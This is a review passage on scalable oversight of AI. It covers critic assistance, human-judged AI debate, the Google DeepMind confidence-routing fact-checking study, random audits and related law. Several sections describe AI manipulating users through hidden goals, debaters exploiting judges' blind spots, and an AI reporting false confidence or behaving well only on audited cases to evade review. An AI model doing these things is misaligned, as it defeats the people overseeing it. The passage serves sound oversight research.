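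The researchers suggest that people treated support for any claim in GPT-4's answer as support for its conclusion. For example, one question asked which of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" was better. The translations differed by a single word. One check GPT-4 suggested was whether the opening words meant "At the funeral, I". Both translations had the same opening words, so this check could confirm part of GPT-4's answer but could not help anyone choose between them. Experts thought that only about 40% of GPT-4's suggested checks were likely to help a non-expert.

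A check is useful only if a wrong answer is less likely to pass it than a right one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases a method on this principle. A person accepts an AI's claim only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known upper limit on how often a false claim gets through. If that limit is 30% and the checks are independent, a false claim has at most a 2.7% chance of passing three of them. The method also needs an estimate of how often people carry out a check incorrectly. A wrong translation would pass the check on the opening Lojban words every time, so passing that check would be no evidence that a translation is right. The difficulty in practice will be finding checks whose limits people can estimate.

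These experiments used old models, simple kinds of help and questions with only two options, and neither included a trained critic like CriticGPT. Bias may not explain the whole rise in confidence, because the researchers did not randomly vary which answer people saw first, so misleading web pages could have contributed. Bias is still a concern in safety testing, because evaluators usually know what the AI has claimed. Someone asked to judge whether a model is honest can guess that the model will say it is. *Confirmation bias* therefore recommends that researchers compare any method of assisted checking with simply deferring to the AI.

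### Assisted checking with newer models

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a similar weakness with GPT-5-mini and more than 420 online participants. On questions where the AI was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, about the same as the AI's. It rose by 17 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly. On questions the AI had got wrong, it rose by only 5 points, which was not statistically significant. With only 122 questions, the study can't rule out a real benefit when the AI is wrong. But people gained mostly when the AI was already right, and they tended to favour its first suggestion even when the second was correct.

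Xu and colleagues also had the AI break each question into smaller ones and pass the parts it was unsure about to people. This improved accuracy on some reading and fact-finding tasks but not on any of the three sets of questions about deception. When the task was to judge whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously, GPT-5-mini asked people about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and never about the suspicious behaviour. Letting an AI choose what people check can therefore leave suspicious behaviour unchecked.

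Even well-chosen parts of a task may be hard to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that current methods for dividing up tasks assume that one person can judge each part correctly. Experts may disagree about some parts of a safety assessment, such as how much an experiment reveals about whether a model is secretly pursuing its own aims. Dividing up the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but it is an open question whether this is true of alignment research.

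Explanations can also make people less critical. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people accepted AI answers more often when they saw an AI-written explanation than when they saw the source document or extracts from it. They also came to trust the answering AI more, although they did not trust the explanation itself more than the document or extracts. This is one reason to show people evidence without the AI's verdict, as researchers at Google DeepMind have tried.

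Assisted review has worked better in at least one legal task. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who review default judgments, which courts issue against defendants who fail to respond. The assistant alone did better than unaided people on every requirement they reviewed, and people who used it generally did better than the assistant alone. They sometimes followed its wrong recommendations on points that unaided people got right, but they gained more from its correct ones. This is clear augmentation, and mostly synergy too, with an assistant that made ordinary mistakes and was not trying to mislead.

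AI critics remain unreliable on harder material. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested whether frontier models could pick the better of two proposed machine-learning experiments that were identical except for one planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws, and their choices depended partly on the order of the two proposals. They also tended to favour specific, conventional-looking procedures, even when the flaw was in those details. The task would be harder in real use, because a critic would see only one proposal, possibly with several problems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight methods of this kind in production.

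The best direct test of resistance to misleading help is an experiment with 120 people in *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026). Participants chatted with an AI before making four decisions: which candidate to hire, which files to share with a coding assistant, which business strategy to present and which fund to invest in. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to hire the weaker candidate. For some participants, a second AI, the "warden", read the conversation and privately warned them when it detected manipulation. The warnings cut the first AI's success rate in achieving its hidden goals from 65.4% to 30.4%, even though the warden was an older and weaker model (Gemini 2.5 Flash, against Gemini 3 Flash).

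The warden also raised false alarms about honest assistants. Participants with an honest assistant made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often when a warden was present. In the investment task, for example, the warden sometimes flagged sound advice about expected returns as possible manipulation.

Whether the warden prevents more harm than its false alarms cause depends on how often assistants mislead people. If a manipulated decision and a decision spoiled by a false alarm are equally harmful, the warden helps overall only if more than about 20% of assistants are misleading. If manipulation is ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 2.4%. These thresholds assume that the warden works as well elsewhere as it did in the experiment. Wachowiak and colleagues only instructed the misleading AI to pursue its goal, and a model trained to get past a warden might succeed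 more often.

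## Debate between AI systems with a human judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Every AI in a debate faces an opponent that wins by exposing its errors, whereas a warden speaks up only when it suspects manipulation.

### How the game works

In the simplest version, two AI systems see the same question and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge, who may know much less than either system, decides which of them gave the most useful true information. One wins only if the other loses. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best strategy, and AI systems trained to win debates should learn to be honest. After training, a system could answer questions without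 debating.

Irving and his co-authors give the example of choosing a holiday. One AI system, Alice, recommends Alaska, and the other, Bob, recommends Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it is warmer, until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A full comparison of the two places would cover hundreds of points, but the debate stays short because each side attacks only the point that matters most.

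Counting prime numbers shows how debate can help a weak judge. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below one million, which is two too many. The judge can't count them all. But Alice must also say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, and Bob, her opponent, says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

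In complexity theory terms, a judge who can do only quick checks can use debate to solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. A judge who checks one AI's answer directly can solve only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. The proof assumes perfect debaters and a judge who makes no mistake at the last step, and Irving and colleagues call it an analogy.

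"AI safety via debate" reports a small experiment without people, in which an image classifier was given only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when an honest program and a dishonest one took turns choosing them.

### A debate about a hidden story

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a debate about a science-fiction story that the judge could not read. The question was who Teena is and what she does in the first two chapters. In both answers, she is a friend and neighbour who goes on a hike with a boy called Eddie. In the first answer, the two look for radioactive minerals, find none and have lunch. In the second, Eddie teaches her about isotopes during the hike.

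The first debater quoted Eddie giving up the search and suggesting that they eat their sandwiches. The second quoted a passage in which Eddie explains how scientists make isotopes. The quotation was genuine, and a judge who saw only that passage might well have believed that it came from the hike. But the first debater replied that Eddie gave the explanation at dinner, after the hike, and quoted Teena's mother asking for it. The second debater quoted more of the explanation but didn't show that it happened on the hike. The judge correctly chose the first debater's answer, with 85% confidence.

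The second debater's quotation misled only because it lacked context, and an opponent had a strong incentive to supply that context. Software also marked each quotation as genuine or unverified, so neither debater could pass off an invented passage as real.

### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

The first experiments with human judges found no clear benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a story from QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues also used. Some workers also saw extracts from the story, and others saw extracts and a human-written argument for each of two answers. The extracts helped, but adding the arguments had no clear further benefit.

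One possible reason was that the arguments did not respond to each other. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments and selected the best 16 of 32 judges, who had up to five minutes for each judgement. The judges answered about 72% of questions correctly with the arguments and 75% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

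In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges could not read the story. The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. In the comparison condition, the judge could question a single adviser, who argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consulting a single adviser (*p* = 0.04). When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, debate's advantage disappeared. As a single adviser, GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges, who did better when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%), so an opponent had little deception to expose.

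Khan and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo, and selected the most persuasive of 16 draft arguments each time. Their 21 human judges each worked through 47 questions. The researchers also ran the experiment with AI models as judges.

| | Judge's access to the story | No help from debaters | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Up to 5 minutes, plus extracts | 75% | Not tested | 72% |
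| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Quotations only | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Quotations only | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Quotations only | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, model judges | Quotations only | 48% | 54% | 76% |

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists three reasons that Michael and colleagues gave for the difference between their result and earlier ones. Their debates were longer, their judges could not read the story, and their judges could ask questions. The ability to ask questions is probably not important, because human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues were equally accurate whether or not they could intervene. Access to the story looks more important, because judges who can search it themselves have less need for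 debaters to search it for them.

### What the debaters know that the judge doesn't

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks with 128 questions each, using models as judges. In three tasks, the debaters could see an article that the judge could not, and debate made all but the weakest judge more accurate than when they answered unaided. In the other tasks, which included mathematics, logic and science, the debaters had no hidden source, and debate gave the weaker judges little or no benefit. On the text-only questions in these tasks, a judge as strong as the debaters did worse with debate than when it answered alone.

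Every judge did better by reading the article than by listening to a debate about it while it was hidden. Much of the benefit of debate in these experiments may therefore come from giving the judge the relevant text. In further support of this, when Khan and colleagues removed the arguments and left only the quotations, their model judge became more accurate, because it was harder to make a wrong answer sound right without arguments. The opponent still matters because a single adviser has no incentive to quote the line that refutes its own answer.

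Later results also suggest that debate helps only when the debaters are more capable than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit for weaker model judges on questions with checkable answers. According to the review of the field in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Elasky and colleagues found that debate without hidden information helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

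What gives a capable AI its advantage may also be harder to show a judge than a quotation. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that such an AI will probably outperform people because it has learned facts about the world that they have not. Its example is AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes from patterns it has learned. Two debaters who disagree about such a pattern may have no passage to show the judge.

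### Debate as a human-AI team

Most of these experiments compare a judge who hears a debate with a judge who has less information, so they measure augmentation. Khan and colleagues found a large gain by that measure, with human judges' accuracy rising from 60% to 88%. But GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% when it read the story and answered by itself, which was better than the human judges with two AI debaters and much better than the model judge.

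The 92.5% score comes from a model that was trying to answer correctly, and overseers can't assume that an AI is doing so. If the AI deliberately gave false answers to more than about 5% of the questions, someone who simply trusted it would be right less often than the human judges of the debates, who scored 88%. The debate score already allows for deception, because one of the two debaters always argued for a false answer. With the model judge, which scored 76%, debate would be the better choice only if the AI gave false answers to more than about 18% of the questions.

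These thresholds are probably too favourable to debate. For the dishonest debater, the researchers used an ordinary model, trained to be helpful and honest, and told it to defend a wrong answer. An AI that had learned to deceive might fool more judges.

Debate should also reduce overreliance, because the judge hears the case against each answer. Someone who asks one AI for advice hears only the case for its answer and has to think of the objections alone. In the study by Michael and colleagues, dishonest human advisers fooled judges 40% of the time, so the judges rejected 60% of false answers. Their overall accuracy of 74% implies that they also rejected about 12% of true ones. In debates, judges were right 84% of the time, which amounts to rejecting 84% of false answers and 16% of true ones. Debate therefore raised *c* in the override formula by 24 percentage points and *w* by about 4.

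Kenton and colleagues found the same pattern when they let the AI choose its own side, which is closer to real use. It chose the right answer on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of other text questions and 71% of questions with images. As a single adviser, it persuaded the judge about as often when it had chosen wrongly as when it had chosen correctly. When an opponent argued against it, the judge was much better at rejecting its wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting its right ones. If an AI is nearly always right and honest, adding an opponent could therefore lower average accuracy. Adding one is more useful in training, where the model learns to repeat wrong answers that the judge accepts.

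### Whether an equal opponent cancels out persuasion

Debate fails if the more persuasive side wins regardless of the truth, and AI systems are already very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive than world championship debaters, even when the debaters chose their issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. The systems were also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

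These experiments tested an AI against a human persuader. In a debate, both sides can be copies of the same model, and the rating system that Khan and colleagues borrowed from chess shows what this changes. Let *d* be the rating of the debater with the right answer minus the rating of the debater with the wrong one. The right answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

If both debaters gain 300 points, *d* and the judge's accuracy stay the same, so an equal opponent cancels out a general increase in persuasive skill. Accuracy depends on how much easier it is to argue for the truth. The judge is right 50% of the time when the truth has no advantage (*d* = 0), 76% of the time when it has an advantage of 200 points, and 91% of the time when it has an advantage of 400 points.

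Khan and colleagues found that the advantage of arguing for the right answer grew as debaters became more persuasive, so judges became more accurate. With a single adviser, extra persuasive skill helped wrong answers more than right ones, so judges became less accurate. This is the most encouraging evidence for debate, but it may not hold on other tasks. Kenton and colleagues also found that the right answer was easier to argue for, but on tasks where debaters had no article hidden from the judge, this advantage did not clearly grow with their skill.

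The rules of the debate affect the size of the advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues attributed the AI's advantage over people mainly to how quickly it could produce large amounts of information. After coaching, human experts could tie with an AI limited to human speed and message length. Khan and colleagues limited each argument to 150 words, which keeps either side from overwhelming the judge with claims. But a short limit can help a liar, since a false claim may take one sentence to make and five to refute. Irving and colleagues try to compensate by letting a debater win by exposing a single flaw.

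Khan and colleagues found that AI judges were less accurate without verified quotations. They warn that a dishonest debater could invent a whole alternative story if quotations are not checked.

### Arguments too long to check

An honest debater can lose to an equally skilled opponent if it cannot find the flaw in the opponent's argument. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice gives a false proof with 100 steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Under the original rules, Bob has to point to the wrong step. If he guesses, he has a 1% chance of being right. Otherwise, the judge sees him attack a sound step, and he loses.

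Earlier theory addressed a related imbalance. The 2018 proposal assumed that an honest debater could do an enormous amount of computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed rules under which the honest side needs only a manageable amount, even if the dishonest side uses vastly more. But a debater still can't point out a flaw without knowing where it is.

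*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, breaks her argument into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each is to be true. Alice must then pick one of his probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low. In the example, Bob could give each of the 100 steps a probability of 99%. Alice can't show that any of these figures is wrong, because she doesn't know where the error is either. The proof would still be weak, because if the errors were independent, there would be only about a 37% chance that every step was right.

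However, a correct proof can look just as weak. If all 100 steps are sound but Bob can only be 99% sure of each, the conclusion again gets a probability of 37%. If he could be 99.99% sure of each, it would get 99%. To guarantee that good arguments succeed, the method needs a condition called stability, which means roughly that the conclusion must not depend on such small differences in probability. Without stability, an honest prover may fail to establish something true, but an honest estimator can still defeat a false argument. Rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one, but a method that rejected most long arguments would be of little use for supervising research.

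An AI system can win a debate honestly and still cause harm. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater could follow the rules and tell the truth while using the transcript to disclose information it should keep private.

### What debate assumes about the judge's errors

Under all of these rules, a person still has to judge a final claim, and the theory assumes that this person is usually right about simple claims. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that a judge may need to inspect only a very small part of the transcript. That saves human effort but also means that one mistake can decide the whole debate. Outside mathematics, the final claim may not be simple. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that many tasks people want AI to do have subjective or fuzzy descriptions.

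A majority vote among judges can correct independent, random mistakes but not systematic ones. Suppose judges are always wrong about one kind of claim, which makes up 10% of all claims, and right about the rest. A dishonest debater who discovers this weakness can steer every debate towards it, and adding more judges won't help. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis in which Voudouris and others show how systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win, and suggest diverse juries as a partial remedy, since people with different backgrounds may not share blind spots.

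Irving and colleagues worried from the start that people might believe whatever they wanted to hear. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested this with people who held either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. The experiment compared 448 debates with 448 sessions with a single adviser, and debate led to more accurate judgements in both groups. But it helped the sceptical group less, even though their prior beliefs were more likely to mislead them. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines whether rhetorical tricks give one side an advantage even when the right answer is known. It notes that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one.

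Carro and colleagues ran the newest large experiment with human judges, recruiting 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the judges began with a false general belief about their topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028), while a single adviser did not improve it.

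The improvement is real, but the final score of 57.6% is low. Each question had two options, so guessing would give 50%, and with only about 90 judges in this condition, the score is not clearly better than guessing. The debaters had no verified quotations, which may explain much of the difference from the 88% that Khan and colleagues found. Voting helped somewhat, with groups improving from 45.8% to 65.3% when the researchers combined the judges' separate verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards brought no further improvement.

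AI judges were much more accurate to begin with. Before reading any debate, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 were each right about 85% of the time. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. A developer who cared only about accuracy would use either model instead of a human judge, but would then be relying on one AI to assess another.

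Experiments with fixed models also can't show what happens when debaters train against a judge and have time to discover its weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studied this with a model as the judge and found that debate made it harder for the AI in training to earn rewards by exploiting the judge's mistakes. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, it stayed reliable longest if the first debater could answer the critic, and became unreliable soonest if there was no critic. But Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Wells and others in which debaters learned to exploit their judge even though the training improved accuracy in mathematics.

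## Sending uncertain cases to people: the Google DeepMind fact-checking study

With debates, critics and assistants, a person still judges every case. Confidence-based routing sends people only the cases on which the AI is unsure, and the AI's other answers stand without review. *Human-AI Complementarity*, by Rishub Jain, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested routing on a fact-checking task. The study is one of the few experiments in which people and an AI together beat an AI that was already more accurate than the people.

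### The task and the raters

The researchers collected 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Raters judged whether each sentence was accurate. In the paper's example, a user asks why some lakes are green, and raters check the claim that certain elements act as fertilizers for algae. The researchers scored the ratings against "golden" labels, each the majority view of three people with special training in fact-checking.

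The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained to split a sentence into separate claims, search the web for evidence on each, select quotations, explain what they showed and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs, which left about 33 on average. The most common verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of outputs that agreed with it became the AI's confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 outputs rated a sentence accurate, the answer was "accurate" with 61% confidence.

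The human raters were 475 people from Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. The team had screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. The raters could search the web, and each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average.

| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| Majority of the people who rated each sentence | 80.6% |
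| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with uncertain cases sent to people | 89.3% |
| AI, with uncertain cases sent to people who saw its evidence | 91.3% |

An appendix gives the human majority's score as 84.7%, which is still below the AI's.

### Why routing beat the AI

The researchers accepted the AI's answer when its confidence was above 62% and used the human majority's answer otherwise. That sent 280 sentences to people, who were right on 71.3% of them, while the AI was right on 60.5%. The gain over the AI alone is

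share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those cases),

which is 14.6% × 10.8 points, or about 1.6 points. In all, people added about 30 right answers.

The 2024 meta-analysis found that human-AI teams tend to outperform both people alone and the AI alone when people are better than the AI at the task. Even when the AI is better overall, routing can create this condition by sending people the cases on which they do better. This requires the AI's confidence to be lower when it is more likely to be wrong. Calibration, meaning that answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, doesn't guarantee this. An AI that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which cases to send to people.

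Sending uncertain cases to people also requires that people's errors be partly independent of the AI's. In this study, people did worse on the sentences that were hard for the AI, but their accuracy fell much less than the AI's. If it had fallen as much, the AI would still have been more accurate than people on those sentences.

The gain was modest and took a lot of work. At the first experiment's average speed, collecting 5.5 ratings for each of the 280 sentences takes about 61 hours, or two hours for every extra right answer. Using one person per sentence would take much less time, but individuals in the next experiment were right on only 67.3% of these sentences. At that accuracy, the gain would be about 1 point.

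The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same data on which they measured the gain, which tends to exaggerate the gain. In a later experiment, new ratings from more practised people gave 90.3% at the same threshold, which is reassuring. But that experiment reused the same sentences and AI answers, so it can't show how well the threshold would work on new material.

### Evidence without a verdict

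The researchers then tested whether the AI could help people with the cases it was unsure about. They divided raters among ten conditions, one with no help and nine with different parts of the AI's output, ranging from a list of search results to the full output with quotations, reasoning, verdicts and a confidence score. In one condition, raters saw a short debate, with one AI output arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was not.

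Search results with the quotations the AI had selected, but without its reasoning or verdict, were the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy on the 280 sentences.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

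The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row. In the override formula, *w* is the share of the AI's right answers that people got wrong, and *c* is the share of its errors that people got right. The full output reduced *w* from 29% to 14%, but it also reduced *c* from about 62% to 45%. Quotations alone reduced *w* to 21% and left *c* about the same.

Raters were significantly less accurate on cases the AI got wrong when they saw its verdict with its confidence, its reasoning or both. The verdict alone had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. The researchers think verdicts and explanations lead people towards the AI's conclusion, while quotations give them material for reaching their own. This explanation fits the uncertain cases particularly well, because the AI's conclusion is wrong about 40% of the time in those cases but the pages it found may still be useful.

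Warnings and extra pay did not solve the problem. The interface told raters in several places that the AI's output could mislead them. In a further experiment, the team offered people double pay for reaching 80% accuracy, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on cases the AI got wrong than those without help. Every form of help also made people slower.

The debate condition produced no overreliance, but it also did not help people when the AI was right, and its overall accuracy was the lowest of the ten (64.9%). It was a weak test of debate because the team had not trained the model to argue both sides, neither side could answer the other, and raters had so much text to read that many may have ignored it.

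The evidence for quotations is fairly weak too. The improvement had a *p*-value of 0.023, and the researchers compared nine forms of help with the same baseline. If none of the nine had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still have a *p*-value this low about 19% of the time.

### Practice made the help unnecessary

In a later round with the same pool of raters, accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences, and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the uncertain ones. Showing quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing the full output with confidence scores now lowered accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

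A plausible explanation is that practised raters could find good evidence themselves, so the AI mainly added its own conclusions. However, the researchers did not randomise who got practice, and some people had also practised on other teams' fact-checking tasks.

Practice, rather than the quotations, may also explain much of the rise from 89.3% to the 91.3% in the first table. The team needed enough ratings for a majority vote with quotations, so it invited everyone who had taken part before. Individuals in that group were right on 75.1% of the uncertain sentences, barely more than the 74.1% that practised people later achieved with no help.

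An organisation that adopts such a tool should keep comparing people who use it with people who don't. It should also recheck the threshold for sending cases to people, because the raters or the AI can improve. Gemini 1.5 Pro is far behind current models, and ordinary raters may outperform a better AI on fewer cases.

### The errors that nobody sees

The AI made about 236 errors on the 1,918 sentences. About 111 were among the 280 sentences that people rated. The other 125, more than half, were on sentences where the AI was confident, so they were not sent to people. Even if people had rated all 280 correctly, total accuracy would have been only about 93.5%.

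Sending the AI's high-confidence cases to the same people would not have fixed this. The AI was more accurate on those cases than any of the human ratings, with or without help, so the change would have introduced more errors than it removed.

Routing helped much less in a later study by Xu and colleagues, which Jain directed. They used GPT-5-mini on a mix of knowledge, reading, fact-finding and deception tasks, and chose their thresholds using separate data. Routing raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, so perfect routing could have reached about 78%, but the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which items those were.

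The AI's confidence scores did not indicate whether its answers were right on the three deception tasks, where it had to judge whether an assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. Across all the tasks, if you paired a right answer with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher score about 80% of the time. On the deception tasks, this fell to about 50%, the same as chance. Recalibrating the scores cannot help when they contain no information about which answers are right.

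People and the AI caught different kinds of deception. In one set of transcripts, people noticed when an assistant was steering a user towards revealing a researcher's email address, while the AI detected suspicious links. An organisation might therefore do better to assign cases by the kind of threat, although the evidence for this comes from small numbers. Xu and colleagues also suggest looking for signs of error in the model's internal activity.

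None of these experiments used an AI that was trying to get wrong answers past a reviewer, which it could do by reporting high confidence in them. Measuring agreement across 50 outputs, as the fact-checking study did, is safer than asking the AI how sure it is, but a model that had learned to lie about one subject could give the same false answer 50 times. The cases that most needed human review would then not be sent to a person.

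The golden labels have a related weakness, because an error that most of the trained fact-checkers missed would count as a right answer. Such errors will become more common as AI takes on harder work. In a December 2024 post about this research, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argued that people and AI have complementary strengths. One reader objected that human answers are not a reliable standard on hard problems, because people give different answers in different contexts and sometimes reject their own answers on reflection.

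Experts may be able to help even when none of them knows the full answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* uses specialists who can only rule answers out, such as a cardiologist who can say that a patient's illness is not a heart disease. Their judgments can be used to measure how often an AI is wrong without identifying the right answer in each case. Suppose there are four possible diagnoses and each specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. If the AI chooses the excluded diagnosis in 10% of cases, its error rate is about 30%.

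### Random audits

The most direct way to look for confident errors is to have people check a sample of confident answers. Utah plans something similar for Doctronic's prescription renewals. The sample must be random, and the AI must not be able to tell which cases are in it, or it could behave well only on those cases.

The number of audits needed depends on how rare the errors are and how good the checkers are. This table shows roughly how many give a 95% chance of catching at least one error:

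| Confident answers that are wrong | Checker catches every error | Checker catches 40% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 7.6% (as in the fact-checking study) | 38 | 97 |
| 1% | 300 | 750 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 7,500 |

Audits can therefore expose a common fault with little checking, but they are a slow way to find a rare one. False alarms make the work harder. If 1% of confident answers are wrong and checkers wrongly reject 5% of the right ones, 750 audits flag about 3 real errors and 37 false alarms. Someone more skilled has to review the rejected answers before anyone changes them or blames the system. In the fact-checking study, the trained fact-checkers would have to do this, because the ordinary raters were less accurate than the AI on these cases.

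An audit of 5% of confident answers also leaves 95% of the confident errors unchecked. It is mainly useful for revealing patterns, such as repeated mistakes about one drug or one kind of applicant, so that the organisation can send all such cases to people. The organisation could also audit a larger share of the answers where a mistake would do serious harm. Audits offer little protection against an AI that can deceive the auditors as well, or against a single disastrous error that takes effect before anyone checks it.

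### How the law treats routing

In the fact-checking study, the AI settled 85% of cases with no human involvement. If a bank decided loans this way, Article 22 of the GDPR would restrict those automated decisions, and the bank would need to meet one of the article's exceptions and provide the safeguards that go with it. A loan officer's careful review of one application does not make another applicant's refusal any less automated. Random audits would also not change this for applicants outside the sample.

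A bank could reduce the problem by leaving every refusal to a person, although automatic approvals would still need an exception. Showing loan officers the evidence without the AI's verdict could also help with the cases they decide, because the bank could more easily show that the officers had reached their own conclusions.

Germany is another exception, because a statute authorises routing there. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, its tax authorities have been allowed to assess returns fully automatically since 2017, but officials must check those that a risk management system selects. Legal 500's *Tax Disputes* (2025) confirms that low-risk cases may still be processed without an official. The German system selects returns by the risk that the taxpayer made a mistake, rather than the risk that the AI did, which is the basis for confidence-based routing. The technical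 details are secret, so taxpayers cannot easily find out why the system did or did not select them.

Choosing who gets a human check can raise its own legal questions. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, considered the tax office's selection tools in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). According to a parliamentary summary of that advice (Tweede Kamer, 2025), an agency needs no specific legal basis for automated selection if it uses the result only to decide whether to take steps such as asking for more information, and if any consequences follow only after meaningful human handling. Other conditions also apply. In a later letter, the authority doubted that the tax office was meeting the conditions in practice and warned that automated selection can lead to biased decisions or even discrimination.

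This advice would help an organisation defend sending a case to a person, but it would help less with the cases that the AI settles alone.

Article 14 of the AI Act leaves more room for routing, because it generally lets a high-risk system act without a person involved in each decision, provided that people can monitor it and intervene. But reviewers who see only the uncertain cases cannot monitor the whole system well. In the fact-checking study, the AI was wrong on about 40% of the cases sent to people and 8% of the rest. Such reviewers would underestimate its overall accuracy and never learn what its confident errors looked like. A deployer that relies on routing should therefore also audit confident answers, watch for changes in the overall pattern of decisions, and give someone the authority to suspend the system.

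*Human-AI Complementarity* calls complementarity a requirement for effective oversight under Article 14. This claim is too strong, because oversight can reduce harm without raising average accuracy.

### Sampura Research

The small gain discouraged some of Jain's colleagues at Google DeepMind, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026). Jain thought they had only begun to explore what was possible. After leaving the company in May 2026, he helped found Sampura Research, a nonprofit that has raised $6.5 million, with another $4.2 million pledged.

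Sampura plans to build "judges", systems that combine people and AI to assess whether another AI is behaving safely. A public leaderboard will compare them with AI-only judges and human reviewers to find out where human input is most valuable. Jain's spring 2026 project, described in Manifund's *Human AI complementarity for identifying harm*, aimed to collect tasks on which people and AI each score below 70% at spotting harm in AI conversations. Such tasks leave more room than the fact-checking sentences did for improvement from combining people and AI.

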